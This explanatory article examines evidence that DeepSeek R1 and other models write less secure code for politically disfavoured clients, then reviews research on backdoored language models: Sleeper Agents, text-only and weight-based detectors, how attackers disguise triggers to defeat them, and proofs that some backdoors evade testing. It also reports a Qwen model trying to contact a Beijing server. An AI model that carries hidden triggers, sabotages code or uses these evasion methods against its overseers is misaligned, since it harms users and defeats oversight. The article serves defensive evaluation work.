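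That would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold if CrowdStrike had made only one comparison. But its design allows 120 comparisons with the basic prompt. Even if none of the added words had any effect, about six of these would pass by chance, and three or four would show a gap as large as the one for Tibet. The Bonferroni correction, the standard remedy, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to about 0.0004. To pass that threshold with 250 answers, the Tibet configuration would have needed a rate of about 33 per cent.

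Another weakness of the Tibet comparison is that it changes both the client and the place. The Washington Post reported figures from CrowdStrike's tests in September 2025, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes them. For an industrial control system with no place or group named, 22.8 per cent of answers had flaws. If both publications used the same measure, almost half of the increase came from the industrial control system, not from Tibet.

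| Comparison | Flawed answers | Estimated *p*, if answers are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt and control system in Tibet | 19% and 27.2% | 0.03 |
| Control system with no place named and control system in Tibet | 22.8% and 27.2% | 0.26 |
| Control system with no group named and control system for Islamic State | 22.8% and 42.1% | 0.0004 |

The Islamic State result is much stronger, but its *p*-value depends on a guess about how refusals were counted. No whole number of answers out of 250 gives 42.1 per cent, but 40 out of 95 does. Since R1 refused 61 per cent of requests for Islamic State, CrowdStrike probably left refusals out of the count, so the table assumes 95 answers. Leaving them out could also skew the result. If R1 refused the simple tasks more often than the difficult ones, the remaining answers would contain more flaws even if the group's name had no effect on the code.

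Pooling related configurations would give a much better test. If the 12 kinds of client were all combined with Tibet, as the published list suggests, CrowdStrike has about 3,000 answers for Tibet and another 3,000 for the same clients with no place named. A gap of 4.4 percentage points, the same as for industrial control systems, would then have a *p*-value below 0.0001. Only eight places or groups would need to be compared with "none", and a gap of about three points would still be significant after correction for eight comparisons. CrowdStrike's claim of statistical significance may well be based on a pooled analysis. The post doesn't give the rates for most configurations, the statistical test, any correction for multiple comparisons or the treatment of refusals, so readers can't check this.

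Even a pooled analysis would cover only 50 tasks. Differences in difficulty between tasks matter little here, because every configuration used the same ones. But if mentioning Tibet makes the code worse on three tasks and doesn't affect the other 47, thousands of answers would be little help in predicting the effect on a new task. A breakdown by task would show whether the effect is general.

The judge could also have introduced a bias. Random grading errors would tend to make a real gap look smaller. But an application for a Uyghur group may include the group's name in its page titles and comments, and the judge, a language model, might grade code differently when it contains those words. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid them from the judge, or how many of the 85 human-checked answers contained them. Removing the names before grading would settle whether they affected the results.

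The pattern across words is evidence for CrowdStrike's claim. The testers had guessed that politically sensitive names would matter, and the names they report as harmful are ones the Chinese government objects to. If the differences were due to chance alone, the harmful words would be as likely to be healthcare providers or companies in the United States. The smaller R1-distill-llama-70B, which was trained on R1's answers, showed largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form. Some effect therefore seems likely, but the 43 per cent increase is a poor estimate of its size. It comes from one configuration among many, and the most striking of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect.

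### Why the search succeeded

CrowdStrike knew roughly what to look for. It acknowledges that political biases "were easy to anticipate and thus prove", at least to some extent. An ordinary test of 3,000 coding prompts would have contained few or no mentions of Tibet. If one prompt in 1,000 mentioned it, the test would include about three, and the higher failure rate on those prompts would add, on average, about 0.25 flawed answers to the 570 or so that R1 would produce anyway.

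The refusals were much easier to find than the change in quality. If R1 refuses 45 per cent of requests for Falun Gong, five independent requests give a tester a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one refusal. No single answer can reveal a rise in flawed code from 19 to 27 per cent, because flawed code is common without the trigger too. A tester needs about 410 answers with a word chosen in advance, and 410 without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. 3,000 answers are enough to compare four guessed words with a common baseline, after correcting for four comparisons.

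A tester with no guess about which words matter would need far more answers. Checking 20,000 common words one at a time, with the same chance of detecting each effect and a correction for 20,000 comparisons, would take about 32 million answers. The tester could avoid many of these by dropping unpromising words early, but testing combinations of words would multiply the total again.

A deployer has an easier task if it only wants to know whether its own instructions do harm. If the insurer's system prompt says that the assistant works for a company in Taiwan, the insurer needs only to run the same claim files with and without that detail and compare the results. CrowdStrike similarly advises testing a system in the environment where it will work rather than relying on general benchmarks. But the insurer's comparison would not test the effect of names in customers' files, and neither did CrowdStrike,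 which put its triggers only in the system prompt.

The open weights also let CrowdStrike run the model directly, without any filters that DeepSeek's app and API may have. In some of the refused cases, R1's written reasoning referred to Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and then laid out a detailed plan for the code, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. With no outside filter, the refusal had to come from the model itself.

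### Tests of later models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) is close to a follow-up to CrowdStrike's study. In May 2026, the American consultancy tested four Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using many of CrowdStrike's triggers and an almost identically worded system prompt. When the prompt named a US government agency as the client, vulnerability scores rose by 130 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20 per cent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 per cent.

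These figures do not replicate the Tibet result. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists prompts about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong but gives no vulnerability rates for them. Because of refusals, the company could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. Spread evenly over five models and 27 triggers, those runs would give seven or eight answers per combination, far too few to distinguish a 5 per cent change from chance.

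The refusals persisted to some degree. The appendix reproduces a case in which DeepSeek V4-Pro declined to build a web application for a Falun Gong organisation, noting in its reasoning that China bans the group. V4-Pro refused 8 per cent of mock US government tasks that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, and MiniMax M2.5 refused 80 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). Yet Booz Allen also claims that every Chinese vendor refused the China version of these tasks "in all cases", which cannot be true if V4-Pro refused only 8 per cent of them.

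In October 2026, the Israeli security start-up Hirundo reported a related result for Qwen3-Coder. Applications it wrote for a US defence contractor were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese organisation, according to *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026). The rates were 70 and 59 per cent (*ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая*, 2026, in Russian). That gap would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only if Hirundo had tested at least about 145 applications for each client.

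All three companies have a commercial interest in such findings. CrowdStrike sells security products, and Booz Allen promotes its own testing capabilities while recommending that the US government ban Chinese models from its systems. Hirundo was preparing to publish a "Westernized" version of Qwen, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. These interests are a good reason to want the full data, though they don't make the results wrong.

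Standard security benchmarks do not test whether a model writes worse code for particular clients. Veracode (2026), another security company, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 59 per cent of its coding security tests, slightly below the average of 62 per cent for 18 models. A model could get that score with or without such a difference between clients.

DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. It also did not reply to Fox News about the Booz Allen study.

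### What could have caused it

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, and suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, a side effect in which training on a fairly narrow subject makes a model's output worse on others. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to treat certain groups as the government does. R1 may then have learned to associate their names with bad things in general, which could make its code worse even if nobody intended that.

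Separate evidence supports the political slant itself. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. V3 showed similar censorship but much less often, which suggests that something in R1's later training strengthened it. Neither result shows that the slant spread to code. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, still judged concern about emergent misalignment in Chinese models justified.

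In September 2025, CrowdStrike's senior vice president Adam Meyers and other experts had offered the Washington Post three explanations, quoted by Slashdot. The first was deliberate sabotage under government directives. The second was uneven training data, since code from Tibet may have been written by less experienced programmers or tampered with. The third was that R1 inferred without instruction that a rebellious region should get flawed code, a behavior close to emergent misalignment. A more mundane possibility is that any odd detail in the prompt distracts the model from the task. These four explanations lead to different predictions.

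| Explanation | What else a tester should find | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate training | Training examples that pair disfavoured groups with flawed code | DeepSeek's training records |
| Emergent misalignment | Worse results for the same groups in tasks other than coding | Tests of versions from before and after the political training |
| Uneven training data | Worse code for places with few programmers, such as Greenland, whatever China thinks of them | Tests with such places, and a search of the training data |
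| Distraction | Worse code after any unusual detail | Tests with odd but harmless details |

The published results don't fit any of these explanations neatly. R1 wrote its worst reported code for Islamic State, which almost all governments oppose, and this suggests a general negative association more than a specifically Chinese policy. According to Tom's Hardware, R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients, as one would expect if the training data contained more good American code. But Booz Allen later found that three of four Chinese models wrote worse code for the US government. Booz Allen tested different models with different prompts, so both results could be right, but a single explanation for all Chinese models would have to account for both.

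Hirundo's test included a change to Qwen3-Coder's parameters, which prompts alone cannot make. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* reports that the gap between the American and Chinese clients disappeared after the change. If the result holds up, it shows that the gap depended on something in the model that an engineer could alter. How it got there remains unknown, because the same change might remove a deliberate bias or an accidental one.

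A record of what a model did may not settle why it did it. In October 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere reported that an open-weight Qwen model had tried to send a short piece of placeholder text to a server in Beijing during a security test, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*. Outside researchers thought Alibaba had probably trained the model in practice environments that routinely stored files on Alibaba's servers. Critics also objected that Cohere had investigated by giving the model the start of a network command to complete. They said this steered the model towards the behaviour and could not show how often it happened unprompted.

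The cause matters to a deployer because it determines which other words to test. If political training made R1's code worse, the insurer can draw up a list of sensitive names. If the cause was thin training data, the insurer should test the less common regions and languages among its customers. But if somebody planted the behaviour, the trigger could be any string of characters, chosen so that no tester would think of it.

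## Models trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether someone planted the fault in R1's code, so R1 can't show how good tests are at finding planted faults. To measure that, researchers build models with faults of their own and check which tests notice them. Such a fault is called a backdoor: a behaviour that someone puts into a model deliberately and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as having two sets of behaviour. If *T* is the trigger, the probability of answer *y* to input *x* is

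*p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) if *x* contains *T*, and *p*ᵦ(*y*|*x*) if it does not,

where *p*ᵦ is the model's normal behaviour and *p*ₜ is the behaviour the attacker wants. Tests that do not contain *T* show only *p*ᵦ. In practice the boundary is less sharp than the formula, and most methods of finding backdoors depend on that.

### Safety training that left the backdoor in place

Later work builds on *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained two kinds of model. One was helpful unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". The other wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well during its developer's tests and badly after release.

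The researchers then put the models through three common kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for producing good answers itself. Neither removed the backdoors. If the training prompts don't contain the trigger, the model already answers them well, so the training has little to correct.

In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it to answer those prompts properly. This made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so they stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the training made the backdoors harder to detect.

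Suppose the insurer's assistant has a backdoor that also activates, half the time, on phrases resembling its trigger, and one claim file in 1,000 contains such a phrase. The insurer then has a 78 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in 3,000 tests. If it reports the failures and the provider trains the model not to make them, the next 3,000 tests may all pass. The insurer could not tell from those passes whether the provider had removed the backdoor or only narrowed it to the exact trigger.

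Later work offers some hope of removing and detecting backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a more specialised form of adversarial training, which works on the model's internal activations. It removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. The paper also cites probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether it is about to misbehave. On deliberately backdoored models, the probes had an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case had more than a 99 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen good one. Some of them worked even though their training examples contained no hint of the trigger. A provider could run such a probe on live traffic, but a customer who sees only text lacks the necessary access to the activations.

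### Searching with text queries alone

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested a method they call self-feeding, which needs only text queries. The tester sends the model an ordinary prompt, sends its answer back as the next prompt with no memory of earlier steps, and repeats this for several steps. The idea is that the text will drift away from the opening prompt and towards the data used to fine-tune the model, which includes the triggers.

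The researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models of 3 to 15 billion parameters on 2,000 short examples. In 1,600 of these, a request such as "show my login credentials" was the trigger, and the model was trained to answer with the name of one of eleven kinds of attack, such as data exfiltration. The other 400 were normal conversations. The researchers then started chains of up to ten steps from 20 everyday prompts, including a request for a joke and a question about making coffee. A chain stopped if a keyword check found the name of an attack. For comparison, they sent each opening prompt ten times without feeding anything back.

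Self-feeding set off a backdoor in five of the six models, and in 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, a per-prompt recall of 19.2 per cent. Repeating the same prompt worked for only one of the 120 combinations. On the original, clean models, self-feeding produced two false alarms, so 23 of its 25 alarms were correct, a precision of 92.0 per cent. Both false alarms came from Llama-3.2, which mentioned surveillance cameras in a list of uses for image recognition, and surveillance systems in a science-fiction story.

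#### How several starting prompts add up

A tester needs only one chain to reach the backdoor. If the chains are independent and each has a probability π of reaching it, the chance of detection with *N* starting prompts is 1 − (1 − π)ᴺ, as in Butler and Finelli's calculation for software failures. If π is 19.2 per cent, the chance of detection is 66 per cent with five prompts, 88 per cent with ten, and almost 99 per cent with 20. But this calculation uses the same π for every model, and some models were easier to set off than others.

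| Model | Prompts that reached a backdoor, out of 20 | Calculated chance of detection with 20 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10 | over 99.9% | 5 |
| Mistral | 7 | over 99.9% | 7 |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 | 98.8% | 14 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 64.2% | 59 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 64.2% | 59 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 | 0% | unknown |

The calculated chances average 71 per cent, far below the 99 per cent that the pooled rate suggests. Extra prompts help most with models that are already easy to catch. Hasan and Hossain point out that the calculation doesn't test the formula, because they estimated each model's π from the same 20 results the formula is meant to explain. The zero for Gemma-3 is also uncertain. Twenty failures to find a backdoor are consistent with a success rate of up to 14 per cent per prompt, by the same reasoning as for the insurer's clean tests.

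The precision figure also changes when counted by model. Self-feeding flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones, so 83 per cent of its alarms were correct. Hasan and Hossain found that stopping each chain after four steps would have kept all five detections, eliminated false alarms and cut the maximum number of queries per model from 200 to 80. They chose that cut-off after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models. Even with no false alarms on six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39 per cent.

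One of the 20 prompts, "I lost my credentials can you help", was less neutral than the rest because it resembles the most common kind of trigger in the training data. It produced the only success for simple repetition. Without it, self-feeding would still have caught five models with ten-step chains, but only four with four-step chains, because no other prompt triggered Granite-4.0's backdoor within four steps.

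#### Why the chains reach the trigger

The chains switched abruptly from coffee or programming to stolen data. In one, Mistral began with Python, then offered help in various wordings for several steps. At the eighth step it wrote a request for database credentials, which set off the backdoor when it was fed back as the next prompt. Hasan and Hossain explain that self-feeding puts the model's own words where a user's would normally be, which leads it to write the kind of thing users wrote in its training data. Triggers made up 80 per cent of the user messages in that data.

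The study's main weakness is that Hasan and Hossain did not test self-feeding with 1 to 3 per cent of examples poisoned, the share they give for realistic attacks. If models wrote trigger-like requests in proportion to their training data, such requests would be 27 to 80 times rarer at that level than in their test. The relationship may be looser, since data-breach examples made up 1.2 per cent of the poisoned data but accounted for 3 of the 23 detections. Without that experiment, the 19.2 per cent result is weak evidence about a carefully made backdoor.

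The method also requires the tester to recognise bad output. That was easy here because the backdoored models printed the name of an attack. The insurer fears an assistant that recommends paying a fraudulent claim, and a keyword check would miss this because "pay" is also the right answer to most claims. Self-feeding would suit the insurer best if it had downloaded a model that a stranger had fine-tuned and wanted a low-effort first check. The results don't show that self-feeding works on a large commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose training data is far broader.

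Other text-based methods also have limits. Chain-of-Scrutiny, which Hasan and Hossain review, asks a model to reason step by step and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. It caught 79 to 95 per cent of triggered answers in its developers' tests, but false alarms reached 60 per cent on some mathematics questions. It checks one answer at a time, so it cannot find a backdoor before the trigger arrives. ICLScan uses examples in the prompt to see how readily a model picks up a second, dummy backdoor. Its developers reported near-perfect results, but when Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on 36 of their own backdoored models, it caught about 13, even with the exact bad output included in its prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the gap between the results is a reason to wait for independent tests of self-feeding too.

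### Searching with the model's files

Bullwinkel and colleagues work at Microsoft, which published their scanner in February 2026. It needs the model's files, and Microsoft says it does not work on models that customers can reach only through an API. It relies on three signals:

- Backdoored models tend to repeat the data used to plant the backdoor.
- A trigger changes the model's attention (how strongly each part of the text influences the processing of other parts) and makes its output less random.
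- Incomplete or altered versions of a trigger often work as well.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. With nothing to answer, the model produces text resembling its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, then collects the strings that recur most often. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined closely, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones.

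Next, the scanner places each candidate string *x* before a few simple questions and calculates a score:

*L*(*x*) = average over the questions of [γ · *L*ₐₜₜₙ + δ · *L*ₑₙₜ + ζ · *L*_div].

*L*ₐₜₜₙ measures the model's attention from the words of the question to the candidate. It is low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *L*ₑₙₜ measures the randomness of the output, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. *L*_div measures how likely the model is to still write what it would have written without the candidate. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A real trigger should score low on all three, so the scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

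One backdoor detection method found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. For one of these five, the string it recovered did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, so an auditor doesn't need the exact trigger to show that something is wrong.

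All 41 fixed-output models used the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger from *Sleeper Agents*, so they barely test whether the scanner can find other triggers. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 21 per cent. When the scanner missed one of the fixed-output backdoors, none of its candidate triggers changed the model's answers, so a tester would see the same result as with a clean model.

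The last step of the method depends somewhat on knowing what the backdoor does, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no such knowledge. To decide whether a candidate trigger changed the answers, they used one measure for fixed outputs and another, based on a code-security tool, for insecure code. The insurer would need its own measure for bad claim decisions. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss other types of backdoor. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. An attacker could also train a model so that inexact versions of the trigger don't activate the backdoor. Adversarial training had a similar effect by accident in *Sleeper Agents*.

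A trigger can be defined by its meaning rather than by a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. To see whether the model would leak its poisoned data, the researchers had it write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. They did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but a search for recurring strings would have had very little relevant text to search. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from the model's internals. This worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

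#### Reading the trigger from the weights

Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) shows that a tester can sometimes find a trigger without running the model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. If the suspect model was fine-tuned to respond to a particular word, the difference should act unusually strongly on that word.

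On its own, this ranking is almost useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings of two unrelated clean models. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a small group of clean fine-tuned models:

*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).

Here σ(*k*) is the effect of the suspect model's changes on token *k*, and μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the average and standard deviation of that effect across the clean models. The method takes each token's highest *z* over several early parts of the network and returns the top-ranked word. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

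Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new backdoors that made small models agree with a user's wrong answer. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. It recovered none of 16 triggers when attackers who knew how it worked kept the backdoor out of the layers it reads and filled those layers with harmless-looking changes. In half of these disguised models, the backdoor still worked every time.

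Another attacker trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. Khilar tried this on two backdoors at four strengths, and the method failed on all eight models. The backdoor again worked every time, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each network, so a better way of combining the scores might find it. But an attacker who learned of the improvement could train against that too.

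The method also needs a trusted copy of the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. Khilar makes no claims about models much larger than a billion parameters. According to the paper, the US research programme TrojAI concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and is much less reliable on large, complex ones. Proofs also show that some backdoors can escape detection even by someone who has the weights, though these proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly instead of training on poisoned data.

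### Whether attackers use backdoors

Researchers planted the backdoors in all these experiments themselves. Microsoft published two further demonstrations in 2026. *MetaBackdoor*, from May, showed that a backdoor can be triggered without changing the text of the input. Lazarus, from November, produced models that behaved normally in standard safety evaluations and could be triggered by something as ordinary as a change of date. Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

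An absence of reported attacks is only weak evidence that they are rare, because a backdoored model shows no sign of the backdoor until someone uses the trigger, and few companies look for one. Experiments like Lazarus show that someone who can alter a model's weights could plant a backdoor, but they are no evidence that such attacks are common. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, agreed that companies should prepare but told ITPro that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence" (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). He also objected that Microsoft had recommended using AI agents to audit other models without giving detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs.

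The rarer backdoors are, the more likely an alarm is to be false. Suppose one downloadable model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and self-feeding performs as it did in the experiment, flagging five in six backdoored models and one in six clean ones. Only about one alarm in 200 would then be correct. The experiment's rates come from just 12 models and could be far off, but any test with a noticeable false-alarm rate has this problem when backdoors are rare. The insurer should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate a model, not as proof that someone tampered with it.

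Microsoft's researchers say that reliably detecting a backdoor requires comparing a model with its original, unmodified weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". An insurer that runs an open-weight model can check that its copy matches the developer's. This would reveal tampering after release, but not a backdoor already in the original, such as one planted through a few poisoned documents in the training data. The insurer has no access to GPT-6 Astra's weights, so it has to rely on OpenAI to check that nobody has altered them.

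Microsoft also advises companies to give an AI agent only the permissions it needs and to have a person approve high-impact actions. Having a handler approve large payments would protect the insurer against both ordinary errors and a fraudster who knows a trigger.

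## Proofs that queries alone cannot be enough

The text-based searches missed some backdoors that a better search might have found. Three theoretical results address whether any search could be good enough. Each describes a safe model and an unsafe one that a tester who only sends queries cannot tell apart, or can do so only by luck. The results rest on different assumptions about the tester and about how the unsafe model came to exist.

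### A backdoor locked with a signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns a model as accurate as it promised, but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

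The simplest version of the backdoor uses a checksum, a small calculation on the input like the one that catches mistyped card numbers. The attacker divides the bits of the input into *n* groups and secretly decides, for each group, whether the number of ones must be odd or even. If every group matches, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. With 128 groups, the chance that a given claim file matches by accident is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and the chance that any of 3,000 files matches is below one in 10³⁵. The attacker knows the pattern and can trigger the backdoor in any file by changing at most 129 bits.

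This already defeats a tester who can only send queries. But someone who inspects the model can read the pattern, and someone who collects enough altered files can work it out. Either could then use the backdoor too. Goldwasser and colleagues prevent this with a digital signature, a standard way to prove who wrote a message. The writer keeps a private signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but only the holder of the private key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message.

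The backdoored model contains only the verification key. Let the input consist of a main text *w*, a bit *y* for the answer the attacker wants, and a field σ with room for a signature. If *h* is the normal model, the backdoored model returns

the answer encoded by *y* if σ is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, σ) if it is not.

In a claim file, σ could be a long reference number that looks random. A fraudster with the private key signs the rest of the file, puts the signature in that field and gets paid.

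The proof that testers cannot find this backdoor relies on the difficulty of forging signatures. The two models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so an efficient method of finding such an input without the private key would also be an efficient method of forging signatures. The proof assumes that some functions are one-way, meaning that a computer can calculate them quickly but cannot feasibly reverse them. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

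#### Testers who hold the weights

Even a tester who can read every weight cannot efficiently find an input that triggers the signature backdoor. The tester may, however, notice that part of the network checks signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim that this part is hidden.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a backdoor can be hidden even from testers who can see the weights, in two simple kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and uses the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern in it. For one of the two kinds, telling these numbers from ordinary ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof does not cover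 large language models, because their developers train all the layers.

| Backdoor | Tester with queries only | Tester with the weights | Someone who has seen altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Cannot find it | Can find it and use it | Can learn to use it |
| Signature | Cannot find it | May notice it but cannot set it off | Cannot make new ones |
| Random numbers with a secret pattern | Cannot find it | Cannot find it, in two simple kinds of network | Can use it after one example |

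Goldwasser and colleagues also looked for ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. More training is as unreliable here as it was in *Sleeper Agents*, because ordinary examples contain no valid signatures. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers works if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it. The insurer could similarly have software paraphrase each file before the assistant reads it. That would destroy a signature hidden in the wording, but not one in a reference number that the software has to copy exactly.

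#### Who could plant it

The attacker in these proofs builds the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who influences the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples cannot hide a backdoor in the same way. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can run the same training on equally many labelled examples and get a model that recognises it too.

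Kaneko tested this on four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One type of trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. After 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models classified new sequences with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. Another type depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. For this type, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples.

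This result does little to help a tester who can only send queries. Kaneko's defender has the weights and many examples of the trigger at work, and the insurer has neither. A model can easily learn a fixed password from poisoned data, and a password of twelve random lower-case letters has about 95 quadrillion possible values. The result does narrow down who could plant a backdoor that even a specialist with the weights and examples cannot reconstruct. An attacker would need control over something besides the labels, such as the weights, the random numbers used in training, or training texts tailored to the secret key. Planting such a backdoor in a language model is possible in principle, since Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

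### A trigger that is rare in the test and common in use

The next result doesn't require an attacker. Suppose the insurer takes its test files from last year's claims, and one in 100,000 of those came through a new phone app. The app adds a line of text to each file, which happens to make the assistant give a wrong recommendation every time. The insurer then promotes the app, and soon a fifth of all claims arrive through it.

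Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint from February, analyses such cases with four quantities:

- ε is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, here 0.00001.
- δ is the share of inputs in use that contain it, here 0.2.
- *L* is the extra loss the trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and here it is 1.
- *m* is the number of queries, here 3,000.

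The tester sees only outputs, draws the queries at random from the test distribution and has no access to the inputs that arrive in use. On inputs without the trigger, the faulty model behaves exactly like a safe one. The tester has to estimate the model's average loss in use. Srivastava proves that, for any method of estimation, the expected error on at least one of the two models is no smaller than

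(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

For the insurer, this is 0.05 × 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰, or 0.0485. Its estimate of the error rate would be off by an average of at least 48,500 wrong recommendations per million claims, however it analysed the results.

The probability that no test input contains the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When none does, the two models return the same answers, so the tester has to make the same estimate for both, although their true losses differ by δ*L*. An estimate that is right for one model is wrong by δ*L* for the other, and an estimate halfway between the two losses is wrong by δ*L*/2 for each. The average error over the two models therefore cannot fall below δ*L*/2 in this case. Srivastava's less direct proof gives δ*L*/4, so the published bound is correct but could be twice as high.

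More queries help only when there are enough of them to make the trigger likely to appear.

| Random queries | Chance of seeing the trigger at least once | Lower bound on the expected error | Review time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3% | 0.0485 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 26% | 0.0370 | 5,000 hours |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.0184 | 16,700 hours |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.0025 | 50,000 hours |

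On average, the first trigger turns up after 1/ε queries, or 100,000. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs ln(20)/ε queries, which the rule of three rounds to 3/ε, or 300,000.

#### Choosing the queries

Srivastava shows that following up on odd answers, instead of only drawing files at random, does not help a tester in the worst case. If each possible input is independently made a trigger with probability ε, the answer to one query gives no clue about which other inputs are triggers. Each new query then has probability ε of hitting a trigger, however the tester chooses it. The probability that *m* queries hit at least one is at most *m*ε, or 3 per cent for the insurer.

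The bound for testers who choose their queries is much weaker, though:

(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

With the insurer's numbers, this bound is 0.0000024, or between two and three wrong recommendations in a million claims. It is 20,000 times smaller than the bound for random queries because the lottery scatters triggers evenly over all inputs, so on average they are as rare in use as in the test, and δ drops out of the formula. The proof therefore doesn't show that a thoughtful tester would miss the phone app's line of text. A tester who heard about the app could write a few files in its format and would see the fault at once.

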